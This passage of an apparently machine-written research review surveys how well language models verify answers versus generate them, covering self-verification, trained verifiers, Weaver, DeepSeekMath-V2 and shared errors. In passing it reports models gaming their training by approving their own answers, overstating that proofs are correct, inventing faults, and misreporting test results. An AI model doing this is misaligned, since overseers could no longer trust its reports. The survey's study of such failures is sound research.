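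The format of the questions could also explain part of this split. Four of the five low-gain benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and none of the high-gain ones are. Test writers make the wrong options plausible, and a guess is right a fifth or a quarter of the time however bad the reasoning behind it. But format can't explain the differences between subjects that Davis and colleagues found, because every MMLU question is multiple choice. Together, the two studies are reasonable evidence that verifiers help more with reasoning than with recall.

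A shortcut for checking answers is only part of what makes a task easy to verify. Across Lu and colleagues' nine benchmarks, verifiers were more accurate on the tasks that models solved more often. The abilities that help a model do a task seem to help it check answers too, so a model that can't do the task at all may be a poor verifier.

### The dispute about facts

Song and colleagues tested factual recall with 3,610 questions from the trivia dataset Natural Questions. Qwen-2 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters answered 14%, 29% and 41% of them correctly. When each model filtered its own answers, its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and sometimes fell. They conclude that factual recall has no significant generation-verification gap, because a model either learned the fact or didn't.

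Davidson and colleagues disagree. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each. After every pass through the data, they asked each model to state each fact, confirm it, and reject a false version. The models consistently learned to verify the facts before they could state them. With more training, their ability to state the facts usually caught up, although it never fully did for the smaller Phi-4 model.

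This gives three stages for any fact. As exposure increases, a model can at first neither state nor verify the fact, then verify it but not state it, and finally do both. Davidson and colleagues found the same order in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but when shown scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. More reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to either ability, as expected if this gap has little to do with computation.

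Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap because their models had already learned the facts thoroughly. That can't be the whole explanation, since the best model got 59% of the questions wrong. The result would fit better if the models had learned some of the facts well and others had rarely appeared in their training data.

The two groups also tested different kinds of wrong answer. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false statements themselves, while Song and colleagues had each model judge answers it had just written. A model probably has more trouble rejecting its own wrong answers, because it already rates them as likely. Another test by Davidson and colleagues supports this. When asked about a song's position in the weekly Billboard chart, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position a week earlier or later than at rejecting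 a random song from the top ten.

Both results can therefore be right. A model may be useful for settling which of two people remembered a score correctly but nearly useless for filtering its own answers to trivia questions. Facts that change are a particular risk. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their open models on a new version of an invented fact, the models stated the new version but also kept confirming the old one. A verifier like that would accept both the outdated answer and the current one.

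### Whether models use the shortcut

A sudoku solution is clearly easier to check than to find, so the puzzle is a good test of whether models take advantage of that difference. Song and colleagues gave Qwen-2 models 288 four-by-four puzzles, with explicit instructions for checking a solution. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 2.1% of them, and filtering its own answers made no difference. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8%, and filtering raised this by 17 points, to about 26%. Most of the models that failed on sudoku could improve their own answers on GSM8K, where checking is less obviously easier than solving.

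After seeing their results, Song and colleagues guessed that the models had seen plenty of mathematics being checked during training, but little Sudoku. They used only base models from 2024. Lu and colleagues' later tests included post-trained models, and Sudoku was among the tasks with high verifier gain. Even so, the small models' failure is a warning about using such models as verifiers, because they may not carry out even an easy check reliably.

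A model may be able to check an answer but not do so unless asked. In over ten million trials on twelve models, Kawada and Kellis separately measured how well a model solves a problem, how well it judges a proposed answer, and how often it adopts the proposed answer when asked to solve the problem itself. Some models could verify answers they couldn't generate, which supports the idea that a model can check an answer without solving the problem again.

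But when solving problems, the models often adopted wrong answers that they correctly rejected when asked only to check. In logic problems similar to 3SAT, they adopted 93% to 100% of such answers. One model adopted every faulty answer in the solving task, even though it rejected all of them in the checking task. Being able to reject an answer made the most difference where checking took the least effort.

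If an orchestrator gives model B a draft from model A and asks for a final answer, B may return the draft with its errors, even though B would have rejected it if asked for a verdict. If the orchestrator instead asks for a verdict in a separate call and acts on it, it doesn't have to rely on B to check the draft while writing the answer.

The usual shortcut for checking code is to run tests, but a new task often has no tests until somebody writes them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models judge programs with how well they write test suites for them. Judging was scored with F1, which penalizes both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected programs and has a maximum of 1. The models scored between 0.74 and 0.90 as judges, but their test suites accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. The suites often enforced requirements that weren't in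 the task description.

The models chose good inputs for their tests but were bad at working out the expected results. When Chen and colleagues replaced the wrong expected results with those from a correct reference program, the suites still caught 94% of the wrong programs. In the `median` example, it is easy to think of trying the list 1, 2, 3, 4, but writing down 2.5 as the expected result means solving the problem for that list. Writing a test therefore requires a small part of the work that the shortcut was supposed to save.

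Chen and colleagues mostly had the models write without reasoning first. When they allowed reasoning, a Claude Opus model closed about two thirds of the gap between judging programs and writing tests, while GPT-5.1 did not improve. Discarding every test suite that rejected a known correct program worked better. For most models, this cut the share of correct programs that the suites rejected from 58–92% to 5% or less. But only 5% to 39% of the suites remained, and the builder needs a correct program to start with.

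### Models that produce better than they judge

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, and then called "7 + 8 = 15" false. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, measured how often such contradictions occur. They asked a model for a correct or a deliberately wrong answer, then asked the same model to judge it. In other tasks, the model had to pick the better of two texts. GPT-4 (June 2023 version) was consistent 76% of the time on average, where chance would give 50%. Its consistency was 95% for trivia questions, 76% for addition and subtraction, and 62% for a puzzle in which the model changes one number to make an equation correct.

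The high agreement on trivia fits the idea that recalling and checking a fact draw on the same knowledge. But Li and colleagues measure agreement, not accuracy, so they count a contradiction when a model gives a wrong answer and then rejects it, which is what a self-verifier is supposed to do. Their result shows that a model's answers and verdicts can differ, but not which are better. The percentages also come from models more than three years old and shouldn't be applied to current ones. The closest recent results, from Kawada and Kellis, concern a different failure, in which the model reaches the right verdict but doesn't act on it.

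West, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Generative AI Paradox* that models can produce output they don't understand. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions. On ten of the sets, at least one of the models beat people at producing answers but did worse than people at choosing the right answer from a list. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of an article when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

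West and colleagues compared models with people, which does not directly test the generation-verification gap, although their result is often taken as evidence against it. A model can be worse than people at judging and still judge better than it produces. The scoring also differed, because crowd workers could approve any suitable reply, while the choosing task had one right answer. The lasting lesson from the 19% is that a verifier's score on crude errors is a poor guide to its score on subtle ones.

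Chen and colleagues report a newer case in which the same model does better at producing than at judging. They gave models a list of words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The best of the Qwen2.5 models scored 0.77 when judging words one at a time and 0.48 when listing all the words that fit. When asked to write a short program that applied the rule, the same models scored about 0.99. The rule was already in the prompt, so they only had to restate it as code. For a task like this, the builder should have the model write the program once and run it, instead of asking the model to judge every item.

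### Learning to check and learning to produce

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved that a model can learn to verify without learning to generate. Their argument concerns a verifier built from a language model's own probabilities. The score of an answer depends on how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model was:

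score = *β* × ln(new probability / original probability)

Razin and colleagues show that a verifier can be trained to score every correct answer above every wrong one by at least a margin *δ*, even if training multiplies its chance of generating a correct answer by no more than *e*^(*δ*/*β*), where *β* is a fixed positive number. If that factor is 10 and the original model wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained model might rank answers perfectly but write a correct one only once in a hundred million attempts.

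Razin and colleagues compared checking with producing on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Finding one is hard in general, but checking one only requires looking up each link. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, to prefer valid routes to invalid ones. It ranked the valid route above the invalid one in 99.3% of test pairs, but it generated no valid routes, even for the networks it had trained on.

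So a model can learn to check without learning to produce. The experiment doesn't measure which is easier to learn, because the group trained the model only to rank routes, not to find them. Davidson and colleagues came closer to such a comparison by training models on invented facts. From the same sentences, the models learned to verify a fact before they could state it. When the group then trained them on unrelated facts, their ability to state the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly. But recognizing a single fact is far simpler than reviewing a program, and the order of learning may differ for programs.

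*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to generate solutions did not improve its ability to verify them, even on the same task. It also reports that training a model to verify its own solutions improved its reasoning. A builder therefore can't assume that a new model that scores higher at solving problems is also better at judging its own solutions.

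Easy checking can also improve the generator. Jason Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which states that the ease of training AI to solve a task is proportional to how easily its solutions can be verified, because each check provides feedback for training. If that is right, generators will improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to verify, and a separate verifier will have fewer errors left to find on those tasks. Some models also do part of the checking while they solve the problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from a separate round of self-verification.

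## How capable the verifier must be

The argument for a verifier that is cheap to run assumes that it checks answers without solving the task again, and that these checks catch the generator's errors. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models as both generators and verifiers. They found that verifiers often solved the problem themselves, and that they caught a weak generator's errors much more often than a strong one's.

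Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The 4,444 problems came from twelve benchmarks: 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 knowledge questions from a harder version of MMLU, and 901 that require reasoning about a written passage or a scientific question. Every model wrote 64 answers to every problem. A problem's difficulty was defined as the average share of correct answers across the models, so a higher value means an easier problem.

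They then took eight of each model's answers to each problem, four correct and four wrong where possible, and had every model judge them. Their main measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the true-accept rate and the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejects. A verifier that flips a coin or accepts everything scores 0.5.

### Verifiers that solve the problem again

Verifiers accepted more of the correct answers as problems became easier, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend. The verifiers' written reasoning suggests why. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob picks either of the two matching balls among his six, so the probability is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, got this right,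 but GPT-4o, as the verifier, calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer.

Zhou and colleagues used another model to search a large sample of GPT-4o's verdicts for the same pattern. On hard problems, GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own solution in 39% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer. These mistakes don't explain most of the wrong rejections, but they are a common enough cause to matter.

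A verifier that works this way can do worse than a coin flip. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It will reject every correct answer and accept any wrong answer that matches its own. If both models choose between the two wrong options at random whenever they are wrong, half of the generator's wrong answers will match, and the verifier's balanced accuracy will be 0.25. Zhou and colleagues saw scores below 0.5 on the hardest reasoning problems, some of which have only three options.

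A verifier that can run code doesn't necessarily test the code it was given. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, a coding agent reviewed 300 short programs with permission to run them. It used commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it ran only its own corrected version of the program. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs, but rejected 18% of the 143 correct ones.

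If verifiers compare answers with their own, a better problem-solver should reject fewer correct answers. The same study found this pattern in two pairs of related models, one of them Claude Opus and Claude Haiku. The stronger models rejected 3.8% and 9.4% of the correct programs, while the weaker ones rejected 18.6% and 18.4%.

### Stronger generators make subtler mistakes

The verifier caught a much smaller share of errors when the generator was stronger. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared only problems that every generator got wrong at least once, so the difference isn't simply due to strong models failing on harder problems.

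Both Qwen models come from the same developer, and their similarity may explain part of the drop. But nearly every verifier showed the same pattern, and so did the versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering.

Weak models make more visible mistakes, such as contradictions, arithmetic slips and missing final answers. When asked for the probability that two randomly chosen primes have an even sum, Llama-3.1-8B correctly wrote that the sum is odd if exactly one of them is 2, but then added the probability of that case to its total for an even sum. A reader can spot this contradiction without being able to solve the problem. Strong models more often miss a case early and then reason consistently, so the verifier has to find the missing case itself.

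A verifier can therefore use a shortcut to catch many of a weak generator's errors, but often not a strong generator's. This weakens the case for using a cheap model to check an expensive one. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct answer by Qwen3-32B, a false-accept rate of 83% would mean that acceptance multiplied the odds of an answer being correct by only 1.2. If 80% of the generator's answers were correct, about 83% of the accepted answers would be.

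Newer models have the same difficulty on some tasks. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten coding models reviewed 1,090 wrong implementations that the same ten models had written, along with a matching correct implementation for each. Seven reviewers, including all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. For every reviewer, the acceptance rate for correct code was at most 15 percentage points higher than for wrong code.

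That result is far worse than in the reviews of short programs, where most models caught nearly all the bugs. The wrong implementations in this study rest on mistaken assumptions, which a reviewer may be unable to notice from the information it receives, and a more capable reviewer won't help if that information leaves out the evidence it needs.

### When problem-solving skill helps

Across all problems, models that solved more were also better verifiers, and the relation was nearly linear. But when Zhou and colleagues separated the problems by difficulty, they found three patterns. The approximate figures below are for mathematics.

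| Problems | How well two verifiers solve them | Their balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (0.2 to 0.3) | 0.4 and 0.6 | Both about 0.7 |
| Medium (0.4 to 0.5) | 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.70 and 0.75 |
| Easy (0.9 to 1.0) | Both nearly 1.0 | About 0.1 apart |

On hard problems, judging does not improve with solving ability. Qwen3-32B solved more of them than Qwen2.5-72B but judged answers no better, perhaps because even a solve rate of 0.6 is too low for reliable checking. On medium problems, judging improves steadily with solving ability, but a 30-point difference in solving came with a difference of only about 5 points in judging.

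On easy problems, verification improves steadily with solving ability until a model solves about 90% of them. Above that level, models with nearly identical solving scores can differ greatly as verifiers. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved almost all the easiest problems, but their verification scores differed by about 0.1. A builder therefore can't choose a verifier for easy tasks based on how well models solve them.

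Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as filters. The large model's advantage shrank on the easiest problems, on the hardest problems and with strong generators. Neither verifier added more than about 10 percentage points in these cases, so the smaller gap does not show that a 7B model is good enough. Easy problems leave few errors to remove, and both verifiers miss the errors on hard problems and those made by strong generators. If two verifiers do equally well, a builder should check whether either is worth using before choosing the cheaper one.

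A small trial can show how capable the verifier must be. Zhou and colleagues measured balanced accuracy on half of their problems and used it to choose models for the other half. On the hardest problems, the verifiers scored nearly the same in the trial, and using GPT-4o then improved the final results little. On somewhat easier problems, GPT-4o scored clearly higher in the trial and produced much better final results. The same method worked for choosing a generator. With Qwen3-32B as the verifier, it selected Gemma2-2B for easy problems, Gemma2-9B for medium ones and Gemma2-27B for hard ones.

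A trial can also reveal verifiers that misuse evidence. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a review where Qwen-2.5-72B rejected a software patch, claiming the official tests had failed, though the record it quoted showed they had passed. The model made this kind of mistake much more often than an 8B reviewer. The paper sensibly recommends that software act on decisive evidence, such as test results, without asking a model to interpret it.

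### Strong writer or strong checker

A builder with one strong and one weaker model can use the strong one to write answers or to check them. Zhou and colleagues compared these options on 181 mathematics problems with a difficulty of 0.7 to 0.8. The table gives the average number of tokens, the units of text that providers charge for.

| Arrangement | Correct answers | GPT-4o tokens | Qwen3-4B tokens |
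|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 93.8% | None | 551 |
| GPT-4o alone | 95.2% | 482 | None |
| Qwen3-4B writes, GPT-4o checks | 95.4% | 193 | 551 |

Using GPT-4o to check Qwen3-4B's solutions was as accurate as using it to write solutions, but took 60% fewer GPT-4o tokens because a verdict is shorter than a solution. This saves money for someone who can run Qwen3-4B cheaply. However, Qwen3-4B alone was within 1.4 points of GPT-4o, so the verifier had to multiply Qwen3-4B's odds of being correct by only about 1.3 to close the gap, which even a fairly poor verifier can do.

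A larger accuracy gap between the weak and strong models requires a much better verifier. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one 90%, their odds of being right are 1.5 and 9, so the verifier's true-accept rate must be six times its false-accept rate for the weak model's accepted answers to match the strong model's accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B. At that false-accept rate, it could raise a 60% generator only to about 82%, even if it accepted every correct answer.

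The reported 75.7% reduction in the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B is also a favorable case, from the same 181 problems. GPT-4o's filtering cut the gap on those problems from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. Over all the problems in each subject, filtering closed 30% to 50% of the gap for most pairs of generators. It helped weak-to-medium generators most, since their errors are easy to catch but they still write enough correct answers to keep.

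The strongest model is therefore better used as the verifier when the weaker model is already fairly good, its errors are crude, and the system can make several attempts. It is better used as the generator when only one attempt is possible, when the weaker model almost never solves the problem, or when no available verifier can recognize the errors, as with the code reviews in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*.

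Checking each step can make the strong-checker policy work with a much weaker generator. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the generator gets each one right half the time. It will produce a fully correct solution about once in a million attempts. If a perfect verifier checks each step before the generator continues, and the generator retries after each rejection, it needs about 40 single-step attempts to finish. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves that verifiers that learn to check steps can also give an exponential improvement. The generator must have a reasonable chance of getting each step right, and the verifier must still be reliable on the unusual solutions that its rejections produce.

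The right choice can also differ by task. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested every assignment of four models to the roles of planner, which breaks a task into steps, and executor, which carries them out. On software tasks, GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax-M2.7 scored 44 points higher than a mix of single-model teams with the same budget. The reverse assignment scored 8 points lower than such a mix. On financial questions, where the four models had similar scores, the assignment hardly mattered.

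The result shows that swapping the roles of the same two models can turn a large gain into a loss, though it concerns a planner rather than a verifier. When Jiang and colleagues added a verifier in a pilot, accuracy rose by up to 9.4% over the best two-role team at a similar cost. In *TeamBench* (2026), which mixed models from three providers, Anthropic's models did best as executors and OpenAI's as verifiers, so the best executor and the best verifier need not be the same model.

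### Training a verifier

A builder can also train a small model to check solutions instead of paying for a more capable one. Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters to verify solutions to the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. All three were better at selecting solutions than Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model that was only prompted to verify them.

Gemini wrote the critiques used to train the Gemma verifiers. To make these critiques reliable, the researchers showed Gemini a correct solution alongside the one to judge, and kept only the critiques that reached the right verdict. The Gemma models learned to write such critiques without seeing the correct solution. Showing Gemini the correct solutions raised the share of problems solved with the 7B verifier from 87.8% to 91.7%.

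The 9B verifier raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy from 73% to 93.4% by choosing among 16 of its solutions per problem. On the much harder MATH problems, which the verifier had not seen in training, choosing among 32 solutions raised accuracy from 28% to 44.6%. Adding some examples of correct solutions to the training data made the models better verifiers, but adding too many made them worse. These are old models, and training might give a smaller advantage over a well-prompted model from 2026.

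### Training both roles together

Since stronger generators make subtler errors, a verifier that is good enough for today's generator may not be good enough for the next one. *RL Tango* (2025) describes improving both at once through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The generator was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the verifier was the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which started out worse at mathematics.

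Training alternated three generator updates with one verifier update. The generator earned a reward for a correct final answer and smaller rewards for each step that the verifier judged correct. The verifier earned its reward when its overall verdict matched the known answer, so nobody had to label individual steps. Early in training, most solutions were wrong, and the verifier learned to reject everything. The group corrected this by giving extra weight to correct or incorrect solutions, whichever were rarer.

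After 200 updates of the generator, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 46.1%, compared with 37.0% for the same training without a verifier. Some of these benchmarks are tiny, and the increase from 10% to 20% on the 2025 AIME contest means three more problems out of 30. The two larger sets each show a gain of about 7 points. The generator was tested without the verifier, so the verifier had improved the model's own problem-solving, not just filtered its answers.

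The verifier improved too. It scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in the steps of a solution. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of the same size used with only a prompt, scored 32.6, and the specialized Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct scored 45.5. Training made up for most of a tenfold difference in size, although a prompted Llama-3.1-70B scored higher, at 52.7.

The group tested whether both roles need training by using two 1.5B models on a simple task, joining the last letters of a list of words. With the verifier frozen, the generator was less accurate than one trained with no verifier at all, because the verifier's inaccurate judgments of its steps had misled it early on. With the generator frozen, the verifier soon stopped improving.

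Other studies also found that verifiers need to keep up with generators. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a frozen verifier made more and more errors as the generator improved. In *V1* (2026), training a model to verify its current solutions gave better results on every benchmark than training it on solutions collected beforehand. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that judges trained on the output of today's models struggle to judge the output of later models, while judging older models is relatively easy. A trained verifier therefore needs retraining when the generator changes.

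Freezing the verifier isn't always harmful. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trained the verifier first, then froze it while the generator practiced revising its answers. The generator's first-attempt accuracy without the verifier rose by about 30% relative to its starting point. The verifier supplied only written feedback, and the reward came from known answers, so a mistaken critique could not directly earn the generator a reward.

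If one model fills both roles and its own verdicts decide its reward as a generator, training can make it approve more of its own answers without improving them. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) counters this by continuing to train the verifier on labelled examples and penalizing it for accepting work that fails.

A capable verifier can be useful in training even if it gives no verdict. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) rewarded a small generator for text to which a second model, the verifier, assigned high probability. After training with the largest verifier, a Gemma model, the generator beat its original version in 70% of comparisons, versus 56% after training with a verifier whose weights were random. Larger verifiers generally gave better results, but a generator trained this way may learn to imitate the verifier rather than to answer correctly.

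### Combining weak verifiers

Several weak verifiers can sometimes replace a strong one if the system can identify which ones are reliable. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduced Weaver, which combines 33 open models of up to 72 billion parameters. Some are reward models, and the others are general models prompted to act as judges.

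Weaver's weights follow from the odds formula. If verifiers make mistakes independently, each acceptance multiplies the odds of a correct answer by that verifier's *t*/*f*. Acceptance by a verifier that accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones doubles the odds, while acceptance by one with rates of 90% and 10% multiplies them by nine. A plain average would count both votes equally.

Weaver estimates these rates from labels for about 1% of the data. It uses the labels to estimate how many answers are correct, then finds the rates that best fit how often each pair of verifiers agrees. If two verifiers err independently, any agreement beyond chance must come from both responding to whether the answer is correct, so a verifier that often agrees with many others is probably accurate. Weaver also discards verifiers that seem too poor to help.

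The generator, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The average results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Average score from ten highly rated reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Adding more verifiers is not enough without good weights. Averaging ten reward models worked less well than taking the most common answer without verifiers. With Weaver, the system slightly outperformed a single answer from OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored 86.7%. Smaller models also benefited: Llama 3.1 8B, with verifiers no larger than itself, reached 70.0%, up from 57.2% for its most common answer.

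Weaver's main weakness is that it assumes models make independent errors. Models that share a mistake also agree with each other, and Weaver can count that agreement as evidence of accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding verifiers brought diminishing returns, which they attribute partly to shared errors on hard questions.

Running 33 verifiers on 100 answers also takes up to 3,300 judgments per question. To reduce this computation, the group trained a single verifier of 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's scores. It kept over 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation used for checking by 99.97%. The group trained and tested the small verifier on answers to the same benchmark, so a builder would probably have to train a new one for each task.

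### Checking the verifier's objections

Mathematical proofs often have no final answer to compare with a key, and a verifier can reject a bad proof for an invented reason. To catch invented reasons, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to check the verifier's objections.

The group collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete proof scored 1, a sound proof with small gaps 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and then give a score. If it followed the required format, its reward was one minus the distance between its score and the expert's. Under this rule, a verifier that correctly scored a bad proof at 0 would get the full reward even if every fault it listed was made up.

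The mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's critiques, and the group trained a meta-verifier on those scores. The group then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating of its critique. The average critique rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the same meta-verifier was used for both the training reward and the final rating, so the increase partly reflects the verifier adapting to that grader.

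Checking a named fault is easier than finding one, and Shao and colleagues used this so that the verifier kept up with the generator. For each new proof, the verifier wrote many critiques, each with a score, and the meta-verifier checked any faults they named. If enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no critique named a genuine fault, the proof counted as correct. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the group reports that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

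The generator's reward depended mainly on the verifier's score for its proof, and partly on whether the generator assessed that proof honestly. Before this training, the generator tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. In the finished system, one model filled both roles. It started with 64 proofs of each problem and wrote 64 critiques of each proof, or 4,096 critiques per problem. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping when a proof passed all 64 critiques.

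Wrong objections add up over repeated checks, as they do over the steps of a long proof. If each check independently rejected 1% of correct proofs, only 53% of correct proofs would pass all 64 checks. Repetition works well against occasional oversights. An error that a single check misses 90% of the time would survive 64 independent checks about once in 850 cases, but an error that the model can never detect would pass every time.

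Human experts graded the final proofs. The system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. One model can therefore check its own work well after enough training, but these results don't separate the effect of the meta-verifier from that of the very large number of attempts.

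### Admitting ignorance

For factual checking, a verifier that can abstain may be more useful than one that always gives a verdict. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) describes a system that uses a weak verifier's score to decide whether to accept an answer, reject it, or send it to a stronger and more expensive verifier.

Suppose a weak verifier is 95% accurate on 70% of claims and guesses on the other 30%, getting half of those right. If it must judge every claim, its overall accuracy is 81.5%. If it instead passes the claims it would guess on to a verifier that has a search tool and is 95% accurate on them, overall accuracy rises to 95%, and only 30% of claims need the second check. This works only if the weak verifier can identify the claims it would guess on.

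Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions, takes the ones each model doesn't answer correctly, and calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. It reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). It reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

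These rates don't measure how much a model knows. If a model knows 90 of 100 answers and guesses wrong on six of the other ten, its rate is 60%. A model that knows only 50 and also guesses wrong on six has a rate of 12%.

They don't measure the quality of verdicts either. A model that guesses confidently might reject a correct date because it differs from the model's own guess, as GPT-4o did with the probability in the ball problem. But judging a fact can be easier than recalling it, as Davidson and colleagues found with basketball scores. A verifier that judged only the facts it could recall would withhold many useful verdicts.

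A high guessing rate also doesn't predict which kind of mistake a verifier will make. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both guess often on factual questions, but in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* OpenAI's were strict code reviewers and Anthropic's were lenient. The tasks and some of the model versions differ, so this is only a hint. A builder who needs a fact-checker should give each candidate a mix of true and false claims, allow "unsure" as a verdict, and measure how often its other verdicts are correct.

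## Errors that generator and verifier share

A verifier that is usually right can still be a poor check on a particular generator if the two are wrong about the same answers. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) gives an extreme case of errors that agree. A language model wrote 48 reports on the accuracy of forecasts of Singapore's electricity demand. In 43 of them, the figure quoted in the report matched the latest result in the notebook where the model did its calculations. Bui and Mai recalculated the answers from the source data and found that 35 of those 43 figures were wrong.

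Two models' errors are *independent* if learning that one model is wrong about a question doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong about it. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and a second accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both. If the second model accepts only false claims that the first also accepts, 5% get past both, ten times as many, even though each model is just as accurate in both cases.

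The errors of a generator and a verifier are rarely fully independent, if only because some questions are hard for every model. Even two models with nothing in common in their training tend to fail together on a difficult proof, so a builder can realistically hope only to reduce the overlap.

### What shared errors cost

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, give a simple formula for the share of a generator's errors that a verifier catches:

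effective recall = *q*(1 − *ρ*)

If a verifier misses every error whose cause it shares with the generator, it catches a fraction *q*(1 − *ρ*) of the generator's errors. Here *q* is the fraction it would catch if it shared none of the generator's failures, and *ρ* is the probability that whatever misled the generator also misleads the verifier. When *q* is 0.8 and *ρ* is 0.5, the verifier catches only 40% of errors.

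In this example, shared failures raise the verifier's false-accept rate from 20% to 60%. If the generator is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts every correct answer, shared failures reduce the accuracy of accepted answers from 88% to 71%.

A false-accept rate measured on the generator's own wrong answers already includes the shared failures, so discounting it again would count them twice. The formula is useful for guessing how a verifier that did well on other errors will do on this generator's errors. Anchan and Sen assume the formula without testing it and don't estimate *ρ* for any real pair of models.

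Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work with the correlation between two models' errors. If the models accept shares *a* and *b* of all false claims, and *ρ* is now that correlation, then:

share that both accept = *ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

Suppose each of two models accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%, so each model accepts about half of the false claims that the other accepts. When the two error rates are equal, as here, this formula gives the same result as Anchan and Sen's, which is that one model catches 51% (0.8 × 0.64) of the other's errors.

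Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, the builder asks both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, in a separate question, whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models say yes to both questions, they share an error. On three of the datasets, after a correction for the models' habit of saying yes, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false. The test could show only that at least 2% to 11% were false, because it can't detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

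### A different vendor, context or prompt

Using another vendor's model as the verifier, starting it in a fresh context or giving it a different prompt does not guarantee that its errors will be independent of the generator's, although builders often take these steps for that reason.

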